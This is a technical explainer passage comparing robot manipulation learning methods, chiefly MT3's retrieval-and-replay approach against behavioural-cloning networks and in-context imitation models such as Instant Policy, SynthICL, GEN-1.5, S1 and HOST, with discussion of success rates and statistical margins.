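Demonstrations mattered more when the instructions left out the goal, as in "build a tower" without saying what the tower should look like. On nine tasks with incomplete instructions like this, programs based on three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 attempts, while programs written without demonstrations never succeeded. Even with demonstrations, the programs failed every attempt at some of the tasks, including folding clothes.

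Encore also failed completely at six simulated tasks that required precise contact, including inserting a key and plugging in a charger. Li and Brock's robot could insert keys because it measured forces and searched for the hole. A robot that can choose a better strategy still needs this kind of feedback.

On a real two-armed robot, Encore passed a cube from one gripper to the other and turned a cup upside down, succeeding in nine of ten attempts at each. Kang and colleagues provided five demonstrations per task. They cite the thousand-task study, but their main comparison is with ASPIRE rather than MT3. ASPIRE is another system in which an agent writes robot programs.

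An Encore program is easier to inspect than a neural network, a programmer can edit it directly, and no network has to be trained for the task. But the agent typically spent about half an hour writing and testing each program in simulation, and it worked best with several demonstrations. MT3 can attempt a task after a single recorded demonstration.

### Putting tasks in order

Longer jobs require the robot to carry out several tasks in the right order. When Dreczkowski and colleagues had Grok 3 plan such jobs, they told it that the robot had one arm and must put down one object before using another.

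Its plan for toast had the steps in a sensible order but left out turning on the toaster, even though that skill is in the published list. Its eight-step plan for a cocktail did not follow the instruction about putting things down, and had the robot stir with a spoon it had never picked up.

When asked to make breakfast, Grok 3 replied that no suitable plan was available because the request was too vague. Dreczkowski and colleagues suggest that a future system could ask the user to clarify the request or demonstrate missing skills. They expect that better instructions to the model would fix many of the planning errors, but they did not test this.

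Even a correct plan can fail because errors accumulate. If each step succeeded independently at MT3's average rate of 78.25%, the robot would complete a three-step job about 48% of the time and an eight-step job about 14% of the time. A robot needs to notice when a step has failed and decide what to do next.

*SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this by dividing recordings into separate actions and learning what must be true before and after each one. For example, it might learn that a cup must be in the gripper before the robot can put it in the sink. It recognises these conditions from the positions of objects relative to each other or to the gripper.

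A planner uses the conditions to put actions in order. If someone removes the cup from the gripper, the condition for the next action is no longer met, and the planner can have the robot pick the cup up again. Shao and colleagues report that planning takes less than a tenth of a second.

SymSkill also corrects the robot's path within each action. In one dimension, a simple version of its rule is

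v = −k(x − x*)

where v is the gripper's velocity, x is its position, x* is the goal and k sets the speed. If k is 2 per second and the gripper is 10 centimetres away, it moves towards the goal at 20 centimetres per second. If someone pushes it to 15 centimetres away, it speeds up to 30 and still heads for the goal. MT3 would repeat its recorded velocities and finish five centimetres off. SymSkill combines several such rules so that the path also resembles the demonstration. *POIL* (2026) applies rules of this general kind, called stable dynamical systems, to learning from a single demonstration.

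In simulation, SymSkill succeeded 85% of the time on 12 single-step tasks. On a real robot, it learned 11 actions from five minutes of recordings of a person handling objects in no set order, and combined them for jobs of up to 12 steps. The 85% figure does not measure success on these longer jobs. At that rate, a robot that never retried a failed step would complete 12 steps only about 14% of the time, so recovering from failures is essential.

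The learned conditions make SymSkill's plans easy to inspect, but SymSkill must fit its rules to the recordings before it can use a new skill. Shao and colleagues describe needing as few as five demonstrations per task, compared with one for MT3. SymSkill also needs the position and orientation of every relevant object throughout the job, while MT3 only needs to estimate how one object has moved, once, before the interaction begins.

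## Does it beat a neural network trained on the same demonstrations?

Yes, MT3 does better with up to 50 demonstrations per task, the most that Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial tried. They found that MT3 did better with three demonstrations of each task than any of the four other methods with 50. But one of those methods, a single network that produces the whole movement, was still improving quickly at 50, and the researchers expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data.

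### The five methods

Dreczkowski and colleagues named each combination of retrieval and behavioural cloning by its alignment method first and its interaction method second:

| Method | Alignment phase | Interaction phase |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 (Ret-Ret) | Retrieval | Retrieval |
| Ret-BC | Retrieval | Behavioural cloning |
| BC-Ret | Behavioural cloning | Retrieval |
| BC-BC | Behavioural cloning | Behavioural cloning |
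| MT-ACT+ | One network for the whole movement | (same network) |

BC-BC and MT-ACT+ use the same type of network, so comparing them shows what splitting the movement achieves by itself.

That network receives the target object's point cloud, measured relative to the gripper, and the description of the task. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns the description into a list of numbers that adjust how the network processes the point cloud. The network also receives its last ten actions, which help indicate how much of the task it has completed. It predicts three steps at a time, each about a centimetre long, and signals when the task is finished.

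People don't always demonstrate a task the same way. If some demonstrations lift a box's lid from the left and others from the right, a network trained only to minimise its average error may aim for the middle. Dreczkowski and colleagues used variational training to avoid this. During training, part of the network summarises each demonstrated movement in a few extra numbers, which let the rest of the network distinguish the alternatives. The training penalises both errors in the predicted actions and summaries that stray too far from a standard bell-shaped distribution.

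The demonstrations contained only the interaction, so the networks could not learn the approach from them. The researchers generated 1,000 simulated approaches for every demonstration, each a straight line from a random pose above the work area to the demonstration's starting pose. The networks' input was expressed relative to the gripper, so moving the gripper ten centimetres left had the same effect on it as moving the object ten centimetres right. The researchers could therefore shift the recorded point cloud in software instead of taking new images.

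Fifty demonstrations of each of 12 tasks produced 600,000 simulated approaches. But all the approaches came from views the camera had recorded. If somebody turned a toaster around, the camera would see a side that might not appear in those views.

Dreczkowski and colleagues also took several steps to help the networks learn from few demonstrations. To stop small errors from building up during the interaction, they shifted the recorded gripper by up to 0.9 centimetres and five degrees and changed the recorded actions to match, which gave the networks examples of recovering from a slight mistake. They hid parts of the point clouds at random to prepare the networks for objects partly out of view, and chose the size of each network separately for each amount of data.

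### What happened with more demonstrations?

The first experiment used four micro skills: opening a box, inserting bread into a toaster, inserting a book into a backpack and scooping a pancake from a pan. For each skill, the researchers demonstrated the task with three objects and kept two more for testing, giving 12 seen and 8 unseen tasks. They compared the methods with one, three, ten and 50 demonstrations per task. With three attempts at every task, the experiment took 1,200 of the 3,450 rollouts.

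MT3 came first at every amount of data, on both seen and unseen tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues show the success rates in a chart and describe the ranking in the text without giving percentages.

With three demonstrations, MT3 outperformed the other methods using less than a sixteenth of the data. Dreczkowski and colleagues report that splitting the movement improved data efficiency by "an order of magnitude" when there were fewer than ten demonstrations per task. This means that the robot needed about a tenth as many demonstrations to reach a given success rate, not that it succeeded ten times as often.

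#### Splitting the movement

BC-BC outperformed MT-ACT+ at every number of demonstrations, although both used the same type of network. The gap was narrowest at 50 demonstrations and wider with fewer, but it did not grow steadily as the number fell.

A probable reason is that the boundary between approach and interaction is built into BC-BC. The demonstrator sets this boundary by choosing when to start recording, and BC-BC has a separate network for each side of it. MT-ACT+ has to learn from examples that any route to the toaster will do, but that the movement into the slot must be exact.

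Dreczkowski and colleagues also compared the average of all four split methods with MT-ACT+ and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Three of those four methods, including MT3, use retrieval, so the average combines the benefits of splitting and retrieval. The comparison between MT-ACT+ and BC-BC, which doesn't use retrieval, is better evidence for splitting alone.

#### Using retrieval

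Retrieval also did better than behavioural cloning in both alignment and interaction. For alignment, Dreczkowski and colleagues compared the average result of MT3 and Ret-BC with that of BC-Ret and BC-BC. They did the equivalent for interaction.

These averages could be misleading, because MT3 uses retrieval in both phases and so counts towards the retrieval average each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MT3 succeeded 60% of the time and each of the other three split methods 30%. Retrieval would average 45% and behavioural cloning 30% in each phase, even though using retrieval in only one phase would be no better than using behavioural cloning in both.

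In the more direct comparison of individual methods, MT3 did better than both BC-Ret and Ret-BC, so replacing either half of MT3 with a network made it worse. For alignment, Dreczkowski and colleagues noticed the difference most in tasks that required precision, such as opening boxes and putting toast into a toaster. The positions and angles were often unlike any in the networks' training data, and the gripper ended up slightly out of place.

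*On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (2023), from the same lab, had already found an advantage in combining the two ideas. It compared the combination with methods that only split the movement, methods that only used retrieval, and methods that did neither, and reported that the combination learned an order of magnitude more efficiently than all of them. The later experiments went further by swapping the method in one phase at a time and by varying the number of demonstrations and tasks.

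### Why might the single network overtake MT3?

The split methods improved rapidly between one and ten demonstrations per task and had levelled off by about 50. MT-ACT+ improved faster between ten and 50 than it had before. From these trends, Dreczkowski and colleagues expect MT-ACT+ to overtake the split methods eventually, but they did not test enough demonstrations to confirm this. They expect the crossover point to depend on how many tasks there are and how similar they are.

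A simple calculation suggests why more recordings of the same object soon stop helping MT3. Its rotation network was trained on turns of up to 45 degrees either way, which is a quarter of a full circle. If the recordings show an object at random angles, the chance that at least one of n recordings is within this range is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

This gives MT3 a 25% chance of having a recording at a suitable angle with one recording, 58% with three, 94% with ten and almost 100% with 50. The failures that remain after about ten recordings have other causes, such as a movement that needs correcting partway through, and more recordings of the same kind do little to prevent them.

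Dreczkowski and colleagues' more general explanation is that splitting the movement gives a method useful structure from the start but limits what it can learn. MT-ACT+ needs many examples to discover that structure, but can then find patterns that a fixed division would hide. This is a hypothesis, and the study tested only four amounts of data, too few to predict how much MT-ACT+ would need to catch up.

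The researchers stopped at 50 demonstrations because ACT, the single-task network that MT-ACT is based on, had learned complex movements from that many in earlier work. However, Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found that ACT can improve a lot with more than that. Cowling trained ACT on a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. It succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations, 18 of 40 with 50, and 37 of 40 with 100. Using 200 produced no further improvement.

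This result comes from one task, with a different robot and a network that used ordinary camera images, so it can't be used to predict when MT-ACT+ would overtake MT3. But it shows that the success rate can double just beyond the point where the Imperial experiment ended.

Dreczkowski and colleagues reported the advantages of splitting and retrieval in both the workshop and journal abstracts. Neither abstract mentions that the single network's results were improving faster, though the journal paper's introduction does.

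### What happened with more tasks?

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the total at 150 demonstrations and varied the number of tasks. They used ten micro skills, adding six to those in the first experiment: grasping a kettle, placing paper in a bin, closing an envelope, folding shorts, placing a spoon on a holder and pouring marbles into a mug. The 15 demonstrations for each skill covered one object, then three, then five. The 20 unseen tasks, two for each skill, stayed the same.

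MT3 still came first in every case. As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 50, MT-ACT+ improved on both seen and unseen tasks, while BC-BC and the methods that used retrieval improved on unseen tasks but got worse on seen ones.

With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, MT-ACT+ performed about as well as it had in the first experiment with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. Dreczkowski and colleagues conclude that greater variety could make up for having fewer demonstrations. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments used different tasks, and dropping paper into a bin is probably easier than pushing a book under a backpack's flap. The improvement on the 20 unseen tasks is stronger evidence, because those tasks and the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

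The researchers suggest that MT-ACT+ benefits from learning the approach and interaction together. Approaches are similar across tasks, while interactions vary, and one network can use both to learn how an object's shape relates to the movement it requires. BC-BC's alignment network is trained only on straight-line movements, which hardly depend on the object's shape. Its interaction network is trained on much more varied movements, but with few examples of each kind. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have done so, for example, by letting BC-BC's two networks share some weights.

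#### Shape or angle?

MT3 got worse on seen tasks because it more often had to choose between a recording of the right object at the wrong angle and a recording of a different object at the right angle.

The formula above gives an idea of how often this conflict arises. It again assumes that the recordings show objects at random angles:

| Objects per micro skill | Recordings per object | Chance of a recording within 45° with the same object | Chance of one with any object in the skill |
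|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 76% | 99% |
| 5 | 3 | 58% | 99% |

With five objects per skill, MT3 would lack a suitable recording of the same object in about four out of ten attempts, although it would almost always have one of a similar object. The recorded movement may still work if the similar object is a slightly wider toaster, but if the toaster's slot is in a different place, the bread may hit the casing.

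This conflict doesn't arise on unseen tasks, where MT3 gains from the wider choice of similar objects and its chance of having a recording at a suitable angle stays the same.

A better similarity score might improve the choice between the two kinds of mismatch, but the robot could still retrieve only demonstrations that had been recorded. Adding demonstrations of the same objects at other angles would reduce the conflict.

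#### Combining demonstrations

A network can blend several demonstrations into a new movement, whereas MT3 has to follow one of them. Blending only helps if the network has enough data to learn how the movements are related. For example, averaging a scoop from the left with a scoop from the right might drive the spatula straight into the pancake. Dreczkowski and colleagues found that with few demonstrations, reliably repeating a successful movement mattered more than being able to combine several.

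### How fair was the comparison?

Dreczkowski and colleagues gave all the methods the same inputs and used one type of network for all behavioural cloning, so that differences in success would come from splitting or retrieval rather than the choice of network. They chose variational training over diffusion models, another popular way to represent several valid movements, because it had already worked well for learning many tasks from limited data. The comparison does not show that MT3 would beat the best neural network available.

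#### The number of attempts

Each success rate in the first experiment comes from only 36 attempts at seen tasks or 24 at unseen ones. The second experiment had larger samples in most cases. For a method that succeeds about half the time, the approximate 95% margins of error are:

| Experiment | Tasks | Attempts per method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, seen | 12 | 36 | ±16 |
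| First, unseen | 8 | 24 | ±20 |
| Second, seen | 10 | 30 | ±18 |
| Second, seen | 30 | 90 | ±10 |
| Second, seen | 50 | 150 | ±8 |
| Second, unseen | 20 | 60 | ±13 |

The difference between two methods' success rates is less certain than either rate. With 36 attempts each, two methods with success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Cowling similarly concluded that 40 attempts per condition were too few to detect differences smaller than about 25 points.

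Matching the test conditions would make smaller differences easier to detect. Abuelsamen estimates that researchers need 57 matched pairs of attempts to detect a 20-point difference between two policies. Abuelsamen also argues that in tests on unseen objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. By that standard, the first experiment's sample size for generalisation was eight objects.

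Even so, these samples are larger than usual. Papers on dexterous manipulation typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition and no confidence intervals, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how they learn. Dreczkowski and colleagues report confidence intervals for all five methods.

MT3's overall lead is more convincing than any single result. It came first on both seen and unseen tasks in all seven conditions, four in the first experiment and three in the second. These 14 comparisons share many of the same objects, so they are not independent, but MT3 is unlikely to have come first every time just because the samples were small. The order of the other methods and the exact shape of their learning curves are less certain.

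Training also adds variation, because the same network trained twice on the same data can perform differently. In Cowling's study, one type of network succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts after one training run and 0 of 10 after another. MT3 doesn't train a network on the demonstrations, so this variation affects only the methods it was compared with. With three attempts per task, Dreczkowski and colleagues had little chance to average over several training runs.

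#### The pose estimator's earlier training

All the methods learned from the same demonstrations, but MT3's pose estimator had also trained on simulated images of many other objects. The simulated approaches for behavioural cloning used only the demonstrated objects. Part of retrieval's advantage in alignment may therefore come from the pose estimator's extra training data.

The pose estimator cannot explain all of MT3's lead. Ret-BC used the same estimator and MT3 still did better, so replaying the recorded interaction must have helped. Neither BC-BC nor MT-ACT+ used the estimator, so the benefit of splitting the movement does not depend on it.

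The researchers could have isolated the effect of the earlier training by first training the behavioural cloning networks on the same simulated objects. Someone choosing a method still gets the advantage, though, because the pose estimator already exists.

#### No pre-trained rival

None of the networks in the comparison had learned from large collections of robot demonstrations beforehand. This matters most when there is little data, which is where MT3 had its greatest advantage. In Cowling's experiment with 12 demonstrations, a fine-tuned version of π0.5, a large pre-trained robot model, succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts, and ACT succeeded in 1 of 40. With 100 demonstrations, π0.5 no longer had a measurable advantage over ACT.

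*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) also found that pre-training reduced the number of demonstrations a new task required. The Toyota Research Institute team compared pre-trained networks with networks trained on a single task, using blind tests and 50 real-world attempts per task for each policy and condition. A pre-trained network might have narrowed MT3's lead at three or ten demonstrations per task.

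How a pre-trained model is adapted can affect the comparison as much as whether it is included, because a poorly adapted model would have made MT3 look better than it is. When Cowling adjusted only a small set of added weights in π0.5, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When he trained the whole part of the model that produces actions, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

A later study, *SID* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested both MT3 and a pre-trained model on six real tasks, such as opening a drawer, hanging up a roll of tape and pouring from a teapot. MT3 and Ret-BC received ten demonstrations per task, while the other networks received 100. One of those networks was DP3, which uses point clouds as MT-ACT+ does.

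The networks' demonstrations covered only part of the robot's work area, and Ma and colleagues tested them with objects inside and outside that part. In a further test on four of the tasks, they disturbed the scene during the attempt. The table shows average success rates, based on 50 attempts per task in each condition:

| Method | Demonstrations per task | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions | Disturbed during the attempt |
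|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT3 | 10 | not tested | 64% | 2% |
| Ret-BC | 10 | not tested | 48% | 7.5% |
| ACT | 100 | 56% | 0% | 3.5% |
| DP3 | 100 | 60% | 6% | 10.5% |
| π0.5 | 100 | 79% | 7% | 75% |

MT3 did much better than the networks in unfamiliar positions, with a tenth as many demonstrations. It also did better than Ret-BC on all six tasks, which supports the Imperial team's finding that replay works better than behavioural cloning for the interaction when data is scarce. The study didn't include MT-ACT+ or BC-BC, so it doesn't test the effect of splitting the movement the way the Imperial team did.

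The disturbances reversed the result. MT3, which uses only one image of the scene, almost always failed, while π0.5 kept processing new images and usually recovered. π0.5 had an easier start, though, because Ma and colleagues kept the objects in familiar positions for the networks. Ret-BC uses a network for the interaction, so it can respond to some changes, but only after it has aligned the gripper using the first image.

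Ma and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate their own method, SID, which keeps correcting the robot's approach as it moves. SID averaged about 90% success in unfamiliar positions with two demonstrations per task. They had less reason than MT3's inventors to make MT3 perform well, and some of their tasks had several stages, while MT3 was designed for single interactions. The results are still useful because they come from another lab using a different robot arm.

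#### No rival on the thousand tasks

Dreczkowski and colleagues did not train MT-ACT+ on the thousand demonstrations. They chose MT3 for the thousand-task test because it had performed best in a smaller comparison, which covered at most 50 tasks.

The larger test differed in ways that might have helped a single network. The researchers turned objects by at most 45 degrees instead of 180, which would have left the network fewer angles to handle. The test also used more demonstrations in total than either earlier experiment, and 402 objects instead of 70, and MT-ACT+ had gained the most from variety. But many skills had only one demonstration, and the network would have had to distinguish hundreds of skills. The smaller experiments give good reason to expect that MT3 would still have outperformed the network, but they can't show by how much.

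## Can one large model learn a new task from a single example?

Several pre-trained networks can now carry out short new tasks after one demonstration, succeeding in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts. They use in-context imitation learning, in which the network takes the demonstration and the current camera images as input and outputs the robot's next movements, without changing its weights.

The networks that MT3 outperformed in the Imperial study had to train on demonstrations of every task. An in-context network, like Duan and colleagues' one-shot imitation network of 2017, instead trains beforehand on many other tasks, each time with an example to follow. In symbols, a behavioural cloning network chooses actions a from the observation o according to

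π_θ(a | o)

where θ stands for the network's weights. An in-context network uses

π_θ(a | o, C)

where C is the demonstration. Teaching the first network a new task means changing θ, which takes training. Teaching the second only means replacing C.

Huang and colleagues define in-context learning broadly enough to include methods that geometrically transfer a demonstration to a new scene. MT3 fits that description, but it uses the demonstration differently.

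### How does it differ from replay?

Suppose someone teaches a robot to open a drawer:

| Stage | MT3 | In-context network |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | Separate networks learn to find, compare and align objects | One network learns to produce movements from examples |
| Teaching | A person records one demonstration | A person records one demonstration, sometimes only as video |
| Approach | MT3 estimates how the drawer has moved, and a planner takes the gripper to the starting pose | The network compares the demonstration with the current images and predicts the next few movements |
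| Opening | The arm repeats the recorded velocities | The network keeps receiving new images and predicting new movements |
| If the gripper slips | The arm continues the recorded pull | The network can steer the gripper back to the handle |

The in-context network can correct its movements, but it isn't constrained to reproduce the demonstration. The movement it generates might be better or worse than the recorded one, and a user can't check all of it before the arm starts.

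### Training in simulation

To learn to follow examples, a network needs at least two recordings of each training task, one as the example and another to show the correct response. In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) generated such recordings in simulation.

Their software places random objects in a virtual scene, picks points on or near them, and moves a virtual gripper from point to point. Sometimes it attaches an object to the gripper to imitate a grasp. It then rearranges the objects and repeats the sequence, keeping the points in the same places relative to the objects. The results are called pseudo-demonstrations because the tasks can be meaningless, such as touching the rim of a bowl and then moving behind a lamp.

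During training, the network receives some recordings of a pseudo-task and has to predict the movements in another recording of the same pseudo-task. The supply of pseudo-tasks is almost endless, so memorising them would help little. Vosylius and Johns trained the main version on the equivalent of about 700,000 different trajectories.

#### Predicting movements with a graph

Instant Policy represents the demonstrations, the current scene and the robot's next movements as one graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Some nodes lie on the surfaces of objects and describe the local shape. Six more mark the gripper's position and orientation. Edges describe the nodes' relative positions, how the gripper moved during the demonstrations, and how those earlier moments relate to the present one.

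The graph also contains gripper nodes for each of the next eight actions, placed where the gripper would be after that action. The network uses diffusion to find the right positions for these nodes. In training, the software adds random noise to the correct actions, and the network learns which way to move the nodes to undo it. When the robot attempts a task, the actions start out random and the network corrects them over several rounds.

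Correcting six points separately could distort the gripper's shape. After each round, the software therefore finds the single movement T that best fits all six corrections:

T = arg min Σᵢ |p′ᵢ − T pᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point before the correction and p′ᵢ is the same point after it. T can only shift and turn the gripper as a whole, so the result is always a possible gripper pose. When Vosylius and Johns had the network predict the actions directly instead of using diffusion, its average success rate in simulation fell by 29%.

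The researchers then tested Instant Policy on 16 real tasks, including hanging up a cable and putting a kettle on a stove. They used the same kind of arm and gripper as the thousand-task study. With two demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 142 of 160 attempts, or 88.75%. They also adapted three other in-context networks to use point clouds, and the best of these reached 41%. Before the tests, they fine-tuned Instant Policy's network on a few real demonstrations of five other tasks, so its training was not entirely simulated.

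The robot had more trouble with objects that differed in shape from those in the demonstrations. In a test of four tasks with such objects, it succeeded in 40% of attempts with one demonstration, 52.5% with two, 85% with three and 90% with four, each showing a different object. A single example therefore often isn't enough when the object changes. The improvement with more demonstrations also shows that Instant Policy can combine them, whereas MT3 has to choose one.

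#### Using colour images

Simulated point clouds are cleaner than those from real depth cameras, and the ones Instant Policy uses contain no colour. *SynthICL* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same lab, replaces point clouds with ordinary colour images from three cameras. Its network learned from 3 million simulated trajectories and no real ones.

SynthICL receives images from up to six moments of the demonstration, such as when the gripper closes or slows down. It doesn't receive the recorded actions, so it has to work out the movements from the pictures. It generates them by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Training mixes a correct movement, x₁, with random noise, x₀:

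x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the correct movement). The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the correct movement is 1 centimetre to the right and the noise is 3 centimetres to the left, or −3. The direction is then 4, and ten steps of 0.4 lead from −3 to 1. During an attempt the correct movement is unknown, so the network predicts the direction from the demonstration and the current images, again in ten steps.

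During training, the network also had to predict what the cameras would show at the next important point in the task. This raised its success rate on 16 real tasks from 65.3% to 79.1%. Qian and colleagues switch the prediction off when the robot is working. The quality of the simulated grasps mattered even more, as the success rate was only about 10% when the software chose grasps at random instead of from a set of workable ones.

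SynthICL's 79.1% success rate comes from 20 attempts at each of 16 tasks, with one demonstration per task. Instant Policy succeeded in 72.5% of attempts at the same tasks. Almost all of the difference comes from stacking cups and stacking bowls, where the objects had similar shapes but different colours or textures. SynthICL succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts at these two tasks and Instant Policy in 19. On the other 14 tasks, SynthICL succeeded in 215 of 280 attempts and Instant Policy in 213. Colour images therefore helped mainly when the robot had to tell similarly shaped objects apart, though SynthICL matched Instant Policy elsewhere without a depth camera or any real training data.

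SynthICL still has difficulty with tight insertions and complicated contact. Its simulated recordings don't include physics, so an object moves with the gripper once the software attaches it. As a result, the network gets no examples of plugs jamming or cups slipping.

### Training on large collections of recordings

Other developers train their models on recordings of the physical world. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model trained for more than eight months on activities in homes, warehouses, factories and other places, with no simulated data. The model has a 30-second memory of video and other sensor data. A user inserts a 3- to 12-second demonstration into this memory, and the rest holds the robot's most recent observations.

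GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks. The tasks Generalist AI describes include opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. Success rose to 83% after ten weight updates per task, using five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. Because those updates were a very brief form of fine-tuning, the higher figure doesn't show what the model can do with one example.

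Generalist AI's developers did not train the model specifically to follow demonstrations, and they are unsure why it can. They suggest that physical work often involves repeated cycles, so a network trained to predict what comes next may learn to continue a pattern. If someone packs ten boxes in a row, for example, the way they pack the first helps predict how they will pack the second. A demonstration in the model's memory could help it predict what to do next in the same way.

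GEN-1.5 could also combine two demonstrations. When given one demonstration of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out, the robot did both in succession, adding movements in between that neither recording contained.

#### Following a video of a person

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August 2026, describes a model trained specifically to follow demonstrations. In training, the model can identify the task only from a demonstration, which may show a different scene, viewpoint or body. Once the model is trained, a person can film themselves doing a task and use the video as the example. In one test, the robot started potting a plant 11 minutes after the recording session began.

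Skild AI compared this approach with written instructions by training two otherwise identical models on the same data, one to follow demonstrations and the other to follow instructions. With 100,000 hours of data, the demonstration model scored 66% on unseen tasks and the instruction model scored 9%. With only 1,000 hours, the instruction model did better on familiar tasks, scoring 53% against 43%. Apparently, demonstrations become more useful than written instructions only when there is a lot of training data.

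The 66% is an average over the steps of a task, and a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. The Rundown AI points out that the score does not show how often the robot could finish a whole job without help. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success and the robot never retried, it would complete a five-step job about one time in eight. S1 often retries after a mistake, so its real rate could be higher, but Skild AI does not report it.

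Skild AI also estimated how much fine-tuning it would take to match a single video. The model that used written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to reach 66%. It reached 86% with 2,000, so collecting enough data for each task still gave the best result.

#### Predicting what the robot will see

A person in a video moves at a different speed from the robot and has hands instead of grippers. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles these differences in three stages. The model first estimates how far the robot has got in the demonstrated task. It then predicts what the robot's own cameras should show next, and finally works out the actions that would produce those images. If the video shows a hand lifting a lid, the model predicts an image of the gripper lifting it.

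Chen and colleagues trained the model mainly on 193,462 robot trajectories covering 229 tasks. They paired different recordings of the same task so one could serve as the demonstration for the other. As a result, they needed only 5,847 human videos.

On tasks that required skills absent from the training data, HOST averaged a 62% success rate with a single human video and took an average of 29 seconds to learn each skill. The best earlier method reached 19% with the same video. Fine-tuning the strongest competing model on 50 robot demonstrations per task raised its success rate to 56%, but collecting the data and training took more than four hours per task. Fine-tuning also made that model worse at tasks it had already learned, while HOST kept its earlier skills because its weights didn't change.

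HOST can store the videos and retrieve the right one when a task comes up again. A robot with a thousand tasks would still have to choose among its recordings, so the retrieval step in MT3 could be useful even if a network replaced the replay step.

#### Using a model with no robot training

In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a general-purpose model could follow demonstrations without robot training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra images from a video of a human demonstration and let it choose movements for a robot arm, showing it an updated view after each one. Separate software checked the movements and carried them out.

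The robot picked up a red towel and a notebook in two of three attempts each with the video, but failed all six attempts without it. Attempts with the video averaged 19 minutes for the towel and 16 for the notebook. Three attempts per condition are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that a model can get useful information from a demonstration without robot-specific training. Cheng and colleagues found that understanding the task did not guarantee precise contact.

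### When does the network follow the example?

Most of these systems differ in too many ways to show why in-context learning works. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, using a smaller network whose training data they could vary. In one experiment, they trained it on 2,000 computer-generated drawings with five demonstrations each, then tested it on 50 new drawings made by a person. For each new drawing, the network received one demonstration and had to reproduce the drawing on a board at a different angle.

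The network's drawings had 80.7% less error than those of a similar network that received only a picture of the finished drawing. A demonstration shows how to draw the lines as well as where they should be. Patel and colleagues examined which parts of the demonstration most influenced the network's output and found that it followed the demonstration step by step, using the part that matched its progress.

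The number of different training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. Brohan and colleagues found something similar with RT-1, but here there is a further reason. A network trained on only a few tasks can often recognise the task from the scene, so it has little need to use the example. When the tasks are two thousand drawings on the same blank board, the network can't tell from the scene which one to draw and has to use the example.

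In a laundry experiment without this variety, Patel and colleagues trained the network on only three tasks: folding the left sleeve, the right sleeve or the bottom of a garment. The robot succeeded in 59 of 75 attempts when given a demonstration, compared with 74 of 75 for a version given written instructions. The version given demonstrations sometimes made the wrong fold, such as folding a sleeve when the demonstration showed the bottom. A short written instruction was enough to identify which of the three familiar tasks to perform.

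How much detail the example needs depends on the task. In the drawing experiment, the network got worse when Patel and colleagues removed the recorded actions or kept less than one image per second. SynthICL works without recorded actions and with images from at most six moments, probably because a few moments are enough to show how to put a mug on a stove, whereas they can't show every curve in a drawing.

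### Is any of them better than MT3?

These results can't be ranked against MT3's 78.25%, even though some of the percentages are close:

| System | Examples for each task | Reported success | Tasks and attempts | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT3 | 1 robot demonstration | 78.25% | 1,000 tasks, 2 attempts each | Simulated objects, plus general image models |
| Instant Policy | 2 robot demonstrations | 88.75% | 16 tasks, 10 attempts each | About 700,000 simulated trajectories, plus a few real demonstrations |
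| SynthICL | 1 robot demonstration | 79.1% | 16 tasks, 20 attempts each | 3 million simulated trajectories |
| GEN-1.5 | 1 demonstration | 59% | 10 tasks, attempts not reported | More than eight months of training on real recordings |
| S1 | 1 human video | 66% of steps, with human help after failures | Not reported | 100,000 hours of recordings in this comparison |
| HOST | 1 human video | 62% | 20 attempts per task | 193,462 robot trajectories and 5,847 human videos |

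A method's average success rate depends heavily on which tasks are tested. SynthICL's success rate ranged from 35% for putting a scanner on its base to 100% for stacking bowls. With this much variation, a different set of 16 similar tasks could plausibly have moved its average by about nine percentage points either way. Instant Policy averaged 88.75% in its inventors' tests but 72.5% when Qian and colleagues tested it on other tasks with a different robot and one demonstration.

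The tasks also start and end at different points. Many of MT3's tasks begin with an object already in the gripper, while SynthICL's robot had to pick up the mug before putting it on the stove. But MT3's thousand tasks include soft objects and precise insertions, which a team choosing ten or sixteen tasks could leave out.

MT3's figure is for objects used in its demonstrations. With new objects, MT3 succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 40% for Instant Policy with one demonstration. But MT3 could choose among recordings of several similar objects, and one of Instant Policy's four tasks was unplugging a charger, which it failed every time when given fewer than three demonstrations.

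A robot's earlier training also affects how new a task is to it. A network trained on thousands of hours of people opening containers may need an example only to identify which container to open. Generalist AI compares learning from a few seconds of data to reminding the model of something "it nearly knows". MT3's networks had no earlier training in manipulation, so the demonstration had to supply the entire interaction.

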